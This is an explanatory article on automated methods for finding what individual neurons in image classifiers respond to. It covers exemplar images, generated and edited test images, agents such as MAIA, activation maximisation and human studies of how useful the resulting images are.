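# Automatically generated test images for finding what neurons in image classifiers respond to

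## What does it mean for a neuron to be selective, and what can a test image show?

Automatically generated test images are pictures that a program makes to find out what a single neuron in an image classifier responds to. The program forms a guess about the neuron, generates or edits images to test the guess, feeds them to the classifier, records the neuron's response to each, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains neural networks through their internal parts. It is useful partly because a classifier can reach the right answer for the wrong reasons. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) points out that harmless lesions in a public collection of skin-lesion photographs often appear next to coloured patches, so a classifier trained on these photographs may come to rely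 on the patches.

### From an image to one number

An image classifier takes an image's pixels as numbers and returns a probability for each category on a fixed list. AlexNet, a 2012 network that is still widely studied, has 1,000 categories. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) describe its layers in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. The first layer has 96 filters, each a grid of learned weights 11 pixels on a side. The network moves every filter across the image in steps of four pixels, multiplying the weights by the pixels underneath at each step and adding up the results. The sum is large where the image matches the filter's pattern. The next four layers apply filters to the output of earlier layers, so they can respond to combinations of patterns. In the last three layers, every unit takes input from the entire previous layer, and the final layer has one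 unit per category.

AlexNet is a convolutional neural network, which means it is built on moving filters. Each filter outputs a grid of values, called an activation map or channel. Researchers who label neurons usually use "neuron" to mean a whole channel, as *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) does. The word can also mean the filter at a single position, and *Feature Visualization* (Olah and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the two.

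A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch by a list of several hundred numbers. Each layer updates these lists using information from the other patches. A neuron here is one entry in the list, say the 300th. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) takes its transformer neurons from layers that give one list for the whole image, so each neuron yields a single number.

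A convolutional neuron yields a number for every position, and someone has to decide how to reduce the map to one value. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, take the average. For a map A that is w positions wide and h high, the activation for image x is

a(x) = (1 / wh) · Σ A(i, j), summed over all positions (i, j).

Other researchers take the maximum, because averaging can give a small, strong match in one corner the same score as a faint match across the whole picture. For example, a 7 by 7 map with 49 at one position and 0 everywhere else has an average of 1, and so does a map with 1 at every position. The maximum is 49 for the first map and 1 for the second.

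### Selectivity, and what the strongest images leave out

A stimulus is an image shown to the network to measure a neuron's response. The terms "stimulus" and "selectivity" both come from neuroscience. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to simple things such as lines at a certain angle, while cells further along the pathway respond to complex ones. An artificial neuron's selectivity is the pattern of which images raise its activation and which do not. A label is a short description of that pattern in words. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) define the purpose of a label as approximating, in a form people can understand, the function from image to activation. By this definition, a label has to be right about the images that don't activate the neuron as well as those that do.

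Researchers usually start by running the classifier over a fixed dataset and keeping the images that activate the neuron most, called its dataset exemplars. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) keep 15 per neuron. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a neuron's effect on the network so few images account for. They switched off the neurons of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, one at a time and recorded how much the network's accuracy and error changed on each image in a standard test set. On average, the 15 images that activated a neuron most accounted for about 0.26% of its total effect. The top tenth of images accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%.

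Images that activate a neuron weakly can also show a different subject from those that activate it strongly. In the same network, neuron 136 of the last block responds strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. Someone who looked only at the exemplars would label the neuron "skiing" and miss its response to dog-like animals.

Earlier researchers called a unit an "object detector" if more than three quarters of the 60 images that activated it most strongly showed the same object. Gale and colleagues found that, over the full range of images, even the most selective units in AlexNet failed to respond to many pictures of their object, responded to many pictures of other things, or both.

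### Testing one feature at a time

Exemplars have a second weakness, which looking further down the list of activations does not remove. They show what occurs together with high activation, but many things occur together in photographs, such as baseballs and red stitching, or animal faces and snouts. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron whose exemplars suggest baseballs, while images built to excite it show stripes. They could not tell from the photographs alone which of the two was needed to activate the neuron.

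A controlled test compares two images that differ in one feature and are otherwise as alike as possible. If the neuron's activation drops when the feature is removed, the feature affects the neuron's response, at least in that setting. Photographs rarely come in such pairs, but three kinds of AI model now make it practical to produce them.

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion or FLUX, produces a picture from a written prompt. Most of these models start from random noise and remove it step by step, using the prompt to guide each step.

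An image-editing model takes a picture and a written instruction, such as "replace the grass with sand", and returns an edited picture. Ideally, it changes only what the instruction mentions.

A vision-language model takes in images and text and writes text. It can propose what a set of exemplars has in common and check whether a generated picture shows what the prompt describes.

An invented example shows how the test works. Suppose that all 15 exemplars of a neuron show a dog on grass, with activations near 8. At least six explanations fit them equally well. Four generated images are enough to separate the six, because each explanation predicts a different row of activations:

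| Explanation | Dog on grass | Dog on sand | Empty grass | Cat on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Grass | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Dog or grass | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Dog, but only on grass | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any animal | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Any animal, but only on grass | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Suppose the neuron's activation is 8.1 for a dog on grass, 7.6 for a dog on sand, 0.4 for a cat on sand and 0.9 for a cat on grass. Starting from the first image, changing the grass to sand lowers the activation by 0.5, and changing the dog to a cat lowers it by 7.2. Of the six explanations, only "dog" fits. If the activations had been 8.1, 1.2, 0.6 and 7.4, in the same order, the best of the six would have been "any animal, but only on grass".

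A text-to-image model draws a different dog each time, so the dog on sand may also differ in breed, pose or light. Editing the original picture holds more of this constant, and testing several images per condition shows how much the activation varies by chance. The test can also rule out only the explanations it was designed to check. For example, a neuron that responds to floppy ears would produce the "dog" row too, and a picture of a dog with pricked ears would be needed to distinguish it from a neuron that responds to dogs. Researchers therefore test in rounds, using each result to choose the next image, and agents such as MAIA automate this process.

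In a study of the human brain, more than 70% of the regions that high activation had singled out for a visual concept failed to respond specifically to that concept in a controlled test. *From Activation to Specificity* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) covered 260 concepts. A language model wrote the prompts, FLUX.2 generated pictures of each concept and then edited the concept out, and a vision-language model checked the results. Another model predicted the brain scans that the images would produce. The test was strict because it compared each picture with whichever of its edited versions produced the strongest response. The figure is little guide to the exact rate in classifiers, since it is based on predicted responses of brain regions. But dataset exemplars can lead to the same mistake in a classifier, where something that often appears with a concept is taken for the concept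 itself.

Adding something to an image can reveal as much about a neuron as removing something. Hesse and colleagues studied neurons that respond to the absence of a concept, meaning their activation falls when the concept appears. Exemplars cannot reveal this, because the suppressing concept is missing from all of them. For each neuron in the last layer of VGG19, another convolutional network, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. The average activation was 2.98 without a patch and 2.68 with a random one, but it fell to 0.94 with a patch from the images that activated the neuron least. In ResNet-50, they found neurons that are activated by features of one dog breed and suppressed by features of a similar breed, which helps the network tell the two apart.

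### Several concepts, conditions and the width of a label

The rows of the dog table correspond to kinds of neuron that researchers find in practice. The simplest kind responds to a single concept. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, as a "dog or grass" neuron would. Olah and colleagues show one in GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. A conditional neuron responds to one thing only when another is present. Hernandez and colleagues describe a neuron in a scene classifier that is active on grass near animals but not on other grass.

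When labelling a polysemantic neuron, it is easy to name one concept and miss the others. For example, the automatic method of Hernandez and colleagues left cupcakes out of its label for a neuron that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes. It is also easy to leave the condition out of a conditional neuron's label and write only "grass".

A label can also name the right kind of thing but be too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that responds to pets. Of their six example images, two dogs and a cat activate the neuron, while a bear, a monkey and a flamingo do not. "Dog" is too narrow because it misses the cat, although every dog does activate the neuron. "Animal" is too broad because it also covers the three images that don't activate the neuron. Exemplars are especially poor at revealing that a label is too broad, because every exemplar of a pet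 neuron shows an animal. A good set of test images therefore needs both images like the bear, which fit the label "animal" but do not activate the neuron, and images like the cat, which activate the neuron but do not fit the label "dog". Measures for scoring labels differ in which of the two errors they detect.

### Labelling from existing images

Automatic labelling is older than the image generators. For *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues assembled Broden, a dataset in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of more than a thousand concepts appears. The concepts are objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For every neuron, they kept the positions with the top 0.5% of activations and enlarged the activation map to the size of the image. They then compared the resulting region with each concept's pixels, dividing the area the two shared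 by the total area they covered. The concept with the highest score became the neuron's label if it scored above 0.04.

The method can only identify concepts that Broden contains, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge. Human raters judged labels for AlexNet neurons that people had already found interpretable. In the fifth layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels people had written. In the first layer, where Broden had few suitable words for simple patterns, they accepted 37% and 82%.

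MILAN, the method of Hernandez and colleagues, removed the fixed list. The team showed the exemplars of about 20,000 neurons to paid volunteers, three per neuron, and trained a captioning model on the 60,000 descriptions that came back. For a new neuron with exemplar set E, MILAN looks for the description d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ · log p(d), with λ = 0.2.

The first term rewards descriptions that a person would plausibly give for these images. The second lowers the score of phrases that people use for almost any neuron. MILAN can produce labels such as "splashes of water", for which Broden has no clear equivalent, but it has also described brass instruments as noodle dishes. Oikarinen and Weng later found its labels often too generic, while Zaigrajew and colleagues found them too specific to capture broad concepts. Both faults are possible because MILAN uses only 15 images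 and cannot obtain more.

CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng published in the same year, needs no human descriptions of neurons at all. It relies on CLIP, a model from OpenAI that turns images and texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for a picture and a text that fit each other. The method works in three steps:

1. Compute how well every image in a dataset matches every entry in a vocabulary, by default the 20,000 most common English words.
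2. Record the neuron's activation, averaged over positions, for each of the same images.
3. Choose the word whose matches best follow the neuron's activations.

It labels five layers of ResNet-50 in about four minutes. In the developers' own check of 500 random neurons, the label was a good match for 65.5% of them on average.

Their tests also measured how much the approach is limited by its vocabulary and its images. They used the neurons of the output layer, where the right answer is the name of the category, and scored how close in meaning each label came to that name, with 1 for identical meaning. The average score was 0.42 with the Broden concepts as vocabulary, 0.53 with the 20,000 words, and 0.97 with the category names themselves, so the method could find the right word almost every time if the word was on the list. Switching to small photographs from another dataset lowered the score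 for the 20,000 words from 0.53 to 0.37.

A longer vocabulary eases only the first limit. If every dog in the dataset stands on grass and every patch of grass has a dog on it, CLIP-Dissect cannot distinguish a neuron that responds to dogs from one that responds to grass, because it compares whole images. Network Dissection does somewhat better because it shows whether the neuron is active on the dog's pixels or on the grass around them, but it cannot show whether the neuron would respond to the same dog on sand.

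## Why is designing test images by hand slow?

Designing test images by hand is slow because each possible explanation of a neuron needs its own images, and someone has to think of the explanation first. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes this work in unusual detail. It covers ten neurons that respond to curved lines and edges, all in one layer of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). At the time, researchers disagreed about whether neurons respond to anything that people can name, and curves made a good test case because they are easy to draw.

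### Testing the curve detectors of InceptionV1

The team made four claims about the neurons. Curves themselves activate the neurons, rather than something that often appears with curves. The neurons respond to many kinds of curve, whatever the colour or brightness. They have no important second function. Together, the ten neurons cover every orientation.

The most laborious tests used only one of the ten, neuron 379 in layer 3b. Each position in this layer depends on a small part of the image, so the team used crops of that size, sampled from the whole range of activations. The crops with the highest activations showed curves at one orientation. Crops with lower activations showed imperfect curves, such as ones that were too flat or slightly rotated. The network replaces negative values with zero before passing them on, but the team also looked at the values before this step. Crops with values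 near zero mostly showed straight lines, and those with the most negative values showed curves rotated more than 45 degrees from the orientation that activates the neuron most.

Many of the crops that most activated neuron 379 came from pictures of clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check, the team calculated how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed to the activation by multiplying that neuron's activation by the weight connecting it to neuron 379. They then generated images of what the main contributors respond to. These images showed curves, which is evidence against the clock explanation.

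Cammarata then sorted more than 800 crops by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing another way, without seeing their activations. The team drew a fixed number of crops from each band of activations, because a random sample would have contained very few that activated the neuron strongly. The groups separated cleanly by activation, but many crops that activated the neuron had not been sorted as curves or imperfect curves. When the team traced the contributions to the neuron's activation for these crops, they found that many contained faint curves. Cammarata had found such curves hard to judge, because looking at hundreds of curves in a row had produced afterimages.

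Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's activity, weighted by how much they add to its average output. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. That is plausible, but the hand labels alone can't rule out that the neuron has a second function.

To test the claim about orientation, the team rotated photographs and measured each neuron's tuning curve, a graph of its activation against one property of the image. Each neuron's activation peaked at one orientation and fell off on both sides, and as it fell, the next neuron's activation rose. If the ten neurons had responded to unrelated shapes, rotating a photograph would not have activated them one after another.

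Photographs aren't labelled with each curve's orientation and radius, so the team also wrote a program that drew curves, varying orientation and curvature separately. They recorded the activation for every combination. The best drawings raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The neurons responded to a wide range of radii but only a limited range of orientations, and changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. But barely visible changes to a drawing sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations, so a test with only one or two drawings could have given the wrong answer.

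Since the neurons tolerated different radii and even straight edges activated them a little, they might have been responding to any shape with an edge in the right orientation. To test this, the team drew sharp angles, then a series of shapes that gradually turned an angle into a smooth arc. The strongest activation was higher for rounder shapes, as expected if the neurons respond to curves in particular, though the team could not draw every possible shape.

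In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) give seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Besides testing the neurons on images, they examined the weights that produce the activations, looked at how later layers use the neurons, and set the weights of a replacement by hand. They still could not rule out that a rare second kind of image also activates the neurons.

### Months for ten neurons, minutes for most others

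Cammarata and colleagues expected to need a week to understand the curve detectors, but spent months on them. Labeling the neurons took only part of that time. They write that they understood the basics at first glance, and they also spent the months developing new methods, building an artificial version of the neurons and trying out ways to trace curves in pictures.

A neuron's tuning curve can still suggest the wrong feature. Photographs showed that neuron 406, in the layer after 3b, responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so it is better described as detecting tilted circles than curves. Its tuning curve had made it look like a detector of upward-facing curves that also responds, for no obvious reason, at two other angles.

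Most neurons get much less attention. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sorts the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into families. It grew out of Olah's project to spend at least a little time thinking about every neuron in the network. A few neurons became the subject of whole articles, while many others received only "a few minutes of cursory investigation". Olah and colleagues have low confidence in some of the categories.

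Images made for curve neurons can be reused if the question is still about curves. *Curve Circuits* (2021) used the drawn curves to compare the hand-built neurons with the originals. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used the same approach on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to break down a layer's activations into simpler components. Some of the components responded to curves at orientations that the known curve detectors don't cover.

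Drawings of curves are little help in testing a different family of neurons. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes 15 neurons in the layer before 3b that respond to fine detail on one side and a smoother pattern on the other, such as a hummingbird's feathers against a blurred background. Testing them took a new set of drawings, which varied the orientation of the boundary and how many times finer one pattern was than the other. Similar neurons exist in AlexNet and two other networks, but the researchers had to look for them in each network separately.

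A short program can draw curves and fine patterns, but it can't easily draw a dog's head, and many neurons in later layers respond to such objects. Olah and colleagues suggest using a 3D model to produce dog heads from different angles, but say that tests like this become "a lot of effort" for more abstract features. A text-to-image model saves the most work for such objects, because a written prompt can replace the 3D model.

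### Seven interactions per neuron

The best figures on expert labour come from *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024), which introduced MAIA. The team recruited eight interpretability researchers to label neurons, so that it could compare MAIA's labels with those of experts. The researchers received the same instructions as MAIA and wrote Python programs to run experiments. They labelled a quarter of the neurons MAIA had labelled: 25 in each of three trained networks, plus about 21 synthetic neurons, which the team had built to respond to a known concept. They used a median of 7 interactions per neuron, and as many as 39 for difficult neurons.

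An interaction is roughly one round of writing an experiment, running it and looking at the result. The researchers had MAIA's tools for generating and editing images, so they didn't have to draw anything or search for suitable photographs. Without these tools, each round would probably have taken longer.

The numbers grow quickly for a whole network. ResNet-152 is one of the networks that the researchers worked on, and He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, give its last stage 2,048 output channels. At 7 interactions per channel, labelling them takes

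2,048 × 7 = 14,336 interactions.

If we assume each interaction takes five minutes, the work would take about 1,195 hours, or 30 weeks at 40 hours a week. That covers one stage of one model, with one person's opinion on each neuron. The full network has 50 blocks of layers in four stages, and their outputs total 47,872 channels. Labelling all of these at the same rate per channel would take 335,104 interactions.

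These totals are probably too low because they use the median, whereas the true total depends on the mean, which a few difficult neurons can raise a lot. For example, if 90% of neurons took 7 interactions and the rest took 39, the mean would be 10.2 and the last stage alone would need about 20,900 interactions. The median also comes from a mixture of layers and networks, so it may not be typical of the last stage.

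### Which parts of the work can a program take over?

Automation helps most with repetition, because a program can run the same procedure on every neuron and start again when a new model comes out. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues paid about $65 to have MAIA, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the underlying model, label 100 neurons from the last stage of ResNet-50, including repeat runs for about ten neurons that received no label the first time. That stage has 2,048 channels, so labelling all of them would cost about $1,330 at the same rate. Extra rounds are also easier to run with a program than with experts. *AnyBottle* (2026), which uses a version of MAIA to label concepts, allows the agent 25 rounds before telling it to conclude.

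Making the images is only partly automatic. Generators and editing models replace the drawing program, the 3D model and the search for matching photographs, but they don't guarantee that two images differ in only one respect. MAIA's editing model sometimes removed the wrong object or changed too much of the picture, so someone or something has to check the results. For simple shapes, a drawing program still works better because it can rotate a curve by exactly five degrees without changing anything else.

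Reading the results means recording activations and judging what the pictures show. The curve study already recorded activations automatically, but Cammarata had to make more than 800 judgements for a single neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues calculated that paying three raters to check every image in a standard set of 50,000 for one label would cost about $600. They reduced this to $0.72 by using two raters and 90 images, chosen mainly from those likely to affect the result most. In a trial with easily recognised concepts such as lizards, the raters were wrong about 13% of the time. A vision-language model can do the judging instead, but it also makes mistakes.

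Thinking of alternative hypotheses is the hardest part to automate. In the curve study, someone had to suspect that the neuron might respond to clocks, or to any edge at the right angle, before testing it. People also chose which property to vary. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) notes that researchers had found such properties by hand, including the orientation of curves and, in another layer, the number of people in a picture. MAIA is instructed to list several hypotheses, both general and specific, and to test them all, but in practice it sometimes generates one image with a high activation and chooses a label that fits only that image.

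Rott Shaham and colleagues therefore say that people still need to supervise MAIA to catch hasty conclusions and failed images. People also decide which neurons are worth studying and how much evidence is enough. At five minutes per label, checking all 2,048 labels for one stage would take about 171 hours, and checking a random 100 would take a little over eight. This sample would give an estimate of how many labels are wrong, but it would not identify the wrong ones among the other 1,948.

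## Can images be optimised directly to excite a neuron?

Activation maximisation is a way to explore what a neuron responds to without first guessing an explanation. A program starts with an arbitrary image, usually random noise, and changes it step by step to make the neuron's activation as high as possible. Researchers often call the result a feature visualisation. Someone still has to look at the image and decide what it shows.

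### Gradient ascent on pixels

The program looks for the image x with the highest value of

a(x) − λ · R(x).

Here a(x) is the activation, R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The search is possible because a network's calculations are differentiable, so a program can work out how a slight increase in any one pixel value would change the activation. The full set of these rates, one per pixel value, is the gradient. Each round has three steps:

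1. Feed the image to the classifier and record a(x).
2. Work backwards through the layers to compute the gradient of a(x) − λ · R(x).
3. Raise the pixel values whose gradient is positive and lower those whose gradient is negative.

Gradient ascent can optimise an image directly to excite a neuron, but without a penalty it usually ends in an image that activates the neuron strongly and looks like noise. One reason is the number of pixel values, which is 150,528 for a colour image 224 pixels on a side. Suppose that the activation changes at a rate of 0.01 per unit of each pixel value, upwards for some pixels and downwards for others. Shifting every value by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the activation would then increase it by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15, although a person would see at most a faint speckle. Adversarial examples, which are images with barely visible changes that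 make a classifier give a wrong answer, exploit the same weakness.

The network's design adds to the problem. Filters that move several pixels at a time use some pixels more often than others, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues consider this an important cause, but say they don't fully understand the noise.

The simplest remedies reduce fine detail, either by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels or by blurring the image slightly at every step, but both also weaken real edges. Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that still excite the neuron after these changes keep raising the activation.

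Such remedies work less well on newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, report that the method of Olah and colleagues needed at least a dozen transformations for networks like VGG, and that it does not give readable images for modern networks, however many transformations are used. Their own method, MACO, treats an image as a sum of waves of light and dark. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (which determines where its peaks fall). MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average in natural photographs and optimises only the phases, so fine detail cannot dominate the image. It needs no λ and only two random changes per step, cropping and added noise.

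### Optimising the input of an image generator

A stricter way to keep images natural is to search only among images that a generator network can produce. The generator G turns a list of numbers z into a picture, and the program looks for the z that gives the highest activation a(G(z)). The gradient passes back through the classifier and then the generator, so each step changes z instead of the pixels. Anh Nguyen and colleagues introduced this approach in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), and it produced much more recognisable images.

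A learned generator makes it harder to tell whether the content of an image comes from the neuron's preferences or from the generator. If the generator has learned to draw ostriches with bodies, necks and legs, it may produce a whole ostrich even if the neuron responds only to the legs. Fel and colleagues avoid learned generators for this reason.

The program can also search without gradients. It keeps a set of inputs to the generator, shows the resulting images, and records the response to each. It then combines the inputs that produced the strongest responses, changes some of their numbers at random, and repeats the process. This evolutionary search works even when nobody can compute how the response depends on the pixels, as with a living brain. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes activation maximisation as a way to find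 preferred stimuli for biological as well as artificial neurons. In the same year, Carlos Ponce and colleagues evolved images for neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys, using each neuron's firing rate to choose the next set. The evolved images produced higher firing rates than the best natural images in the experiment.

### Optimising a prompt

A text-to-image model is a generator too, and its input is text, so the optimised input might also serve as a label. *Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) optimises part of the prompt for a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. This part is a "soft prompt", a list of numbers that replaces a word but need not correspond to any real one. The program draws new starting noise at every optimisation step, because a prompt optimised for one noise pattern would work only for that pattern. It also uses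 a fast diffusion model with fewer than ten denoising steps, since the gradient has to pass back through all of them.

The team compared DiffExplainer with the 2016 generator method on CaffeNet, an older classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs. For the category "bee", the older method drew bees, while DiffExplainer drew flowers. For "dog sled", DiffExplainer drew dogs, snow and trees, and for "flagpole" it drew the US flag. If an image of flowers without a bee strongly activates the "bee" output, that output does not require a bee, though a bee may still affect it. Like the older method, DiffExplainer depends on a generator, but its text-to-image model can draw a much wider range of subjects.

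DiffExplainer also works for hidden neurons. In a study, 100 postgraduate computer science students saw photographs with the regions that activated a neuron highlighted, and rated from 1 to 5 how closely an optimised image resembled those regions. DiffExplainer's images scored 3.08 on average, against 2.40 for an earlier method that altered an existing image to increase the activation. However, the optimisation is unstable, and some random starting points lead to unclear images.

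Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, replace the soft prompt with real words. The procedure runs as follows:

1. A template contains some fixed text and several blanks. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, predicts a word for each blank. BERT's own weights stay fixed. The program optimises only a list of numbers placed before the template, which changes BERT's predictions.
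2. A calculation called Gumbel-softmax selects one word for each blank in a way that still lets the gradient through.
3. Stable Diffusion draws an image from the completed prompt, and the classifier processes it.
4. The program computes a loss, a number to make as small as possible. For a hidden neuron with activation n, the loss is −n. For an output category with probability p, it is −log p.
5. The gradient passes back through the classifier, Stable Diffusion and BERT to the numbers before the template, and the program adjusts them.

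The gradient was too weak after this long route for the search to work reliably, so the team added a second loss term as a more direct signal. For each blank, the program records the word with the best average result so far, and the new term pushes BERT towards predicting that word.

To measure the effect, the team drew 100 images for each of 30 ImageNet categories and counted how many activated the intended category. In half of the categories, people had judged the classifier's important features to be core, meaning part of the object. In the other half they had judged them spurious, such as a typical background. The table gives the average number of successful images out of 100:

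| Source of the prompt | Spurious features | Core features | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category name only | 43.1 | 86.4 | 64.7 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 | 59.9 |
| Captions from DiffExplainer | 33.2 | 47.7 | 39.8 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 | 75.4 |

Almost all of DEXTER's advantage over the plain category name comes from the categories with spurious features, where the name omits what the classifier relies on. The third row may understate DiffExplainer's performance because it uses captions instead of the optimised soft prompts. DEXTER's average fell from 75.4 to 11.8 without the second signal.

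Kopf and colleagues point out that activation maximisation does not scale if people have to inspect every image. DEXTER instead uses a vision-language model to caption 50 optimised images, and a second instance of the model writes a report from the captions. The DEXTER team tested the reports on classifiers that distinguished people in their twenties from people in their fifties. Some of the classifiers had been trained on data with too many men in one age group and too many women in the other. Human raters gave the reports an average of 4.0 out of 5, but they had been told about the bias in advance, so the scores don't show whether a reader could have discovered it from the report.

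A second test is more informative about the reports' accuracy. The team added the most prominent visual cue from each report to the prompt for new images, and the activation rose. This confirms that the cue matters to the classifier, at least in images like these. The test also goes beyond activation maximisation by checking a stated hypothesis.

Most of these results are for output categories, where we already know roughly what to expect from the category's name. The optimisation takes about ten minutes per category. At the same rate, the 2,048 channels in the last stage of ResNet-50 would take 341 hours on one machine. The method also requires computing gradients, which uses a lot of memory and limits the choice of image generator. This is one reason Zaigrajew and colleagues built LINE to work without gradients.

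### Do the images help people predict activations?

If an optimised image shows what a neuron responds to, a person who has seen it should be able to predict which new images will activate the neuron. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on channels of InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for a channel, some with very high and some with very low activations. They then chose which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly. The photographs came from opposite ends of the activation range, which made the task as easy as possible.

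The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised references, compared with 50% for guessing. With ordinary photographs they chose correctly 92% of the time, and their correct answers came almost four seconds faster on average. In a second experiment with 23 participants, a single photograph also helped more than a single optimised image (73% correct against about 65%). Experts did no better than other participants, and participants did only slightly better on channels that researchers had picked as easy to interpret.

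Photographs may have had an advantage because the participants had to judge photographs. The team argues that this is the right test because people mainly want to explain how a network handles natural images. That is reasonable for a classifier in ordinary use, but the experiment does not rule out that optimised images are better for other purposes, such as isolating what causes a neuron to respond.

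The main advantage Olah and colleagues claim for optimisation over dataset exemplars is that it isolates what causes a neuron to respond. For example, an optimised image might contain a dog's eye without the face. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. In one copy the patch lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation.

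Each kind of reference was shown to 50 participants. Participants without references were right 60% of the time, and those with optimised images 67%. Photographs, blurred photographs with one sharp region, and a mixture of photographs and optimised images all gave 66% or 67%. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have scored 63% without any information about the channel. Optimised images therefore helped a little, but no more than photographs, even on a task that should have favoured them. The task may have been difficult partly because the patches all had the same size and shape and could not cover a feature exactly.

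The results hold beyond one network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units in nine networks. Photographs were more helpful than optimised images in every network for which they tested both. For two of the networks, they also made the choice harder by using photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very extremes. Accuracy fell almost to chance with optimised images, but it also fell sharply with photographs, so the problem is partly with extreme images in general.

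These three studies tested images made with the method of Olah and colleagues or a version of it, and newer methods might do better. The 2025 study of DEXTER included 100 online participants, who compared optimised images with highlighted regions of photographs and said what kind of similarity they saw. More of them saw a similarity in meaning or context with DEXTER's images than with DiffExplainer's, while DiffExplainer's did better on shape, texture and colour. Seeing such similarities can help someone name a feature, but this task didn't test whether participants could predict an activation.

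### Changing the visualisation without changing the behaviour

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualisations are unrelated to how they process photographs. In one example, they combined a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to feathers with another that responds to donuts. They added a small classifier that is 99.49% accurate at distinguishing photographs from the images that arise during optimisation. Depending on its output, extra units pass on either the feather signal or the donut signal. The combined unit responds to feathers in photographs, but activation maximisation produces an image of a donut.

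The team did this for every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method needs no added classifier. Optimised images often produce much higher activations than any photograph, so this method adds units that stay at zero until the activation exceeds the natural range. The team used it to give all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 nearly the same visualisation, without any loss of accuracy.

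Both methods require someone to alter the network, so they matter most when an outside auditor examines a model that its developer may have altered. To test whether an ordinary network has a similar problem, the team compared how InceptionV1 processes photographs of a category and the optimised image for that category. In the first two thirds of the layers, the optimised image's activations differed from those of the matching photographs about as much as the activations of photographs from a different category did. They became more similar only in the last third.

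Some difference is harmless, because an optimised image can have odd colours and textures and still show the right object. The team accepts this for low-level features but argues that layers responding to object parts should treat both kinds of image alike. The test covered only the output units of one network and one visualisation method, so it does not show how large the mismatch is for hidden neurons or for images from a diffusion model.

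Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to neural networks in general. Even if someone knows which images produce the highest and lowest activations, and the exact activation for each, other functions with the same two extremes can have very different values in between. Without further knowledge of the function, the prediction with the smallest guaranteed error for a new image is halfway between the extremes, which can be wrong by half the range. In the dog example, all six explanations predict an activation of 8 for a dog on grass, so activation maximisation could return the same picture for all six.

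### What an optimised image can and cannot tell

Olah and colleagues warned in 2017 that one optimised image may show only part of what a neuron responds to. They instead optimised several images at once, adding a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. For one neuron, a single image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron responds to the top of a dog's head. The varied set included images without eyes and one with upward curves, so the team concluded that the neuron responds mostly to fur texture. Dataset images that strongly excited the neuron supported this conclusion, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. The extra term can also add features unrelated to the neuron, including eyes.

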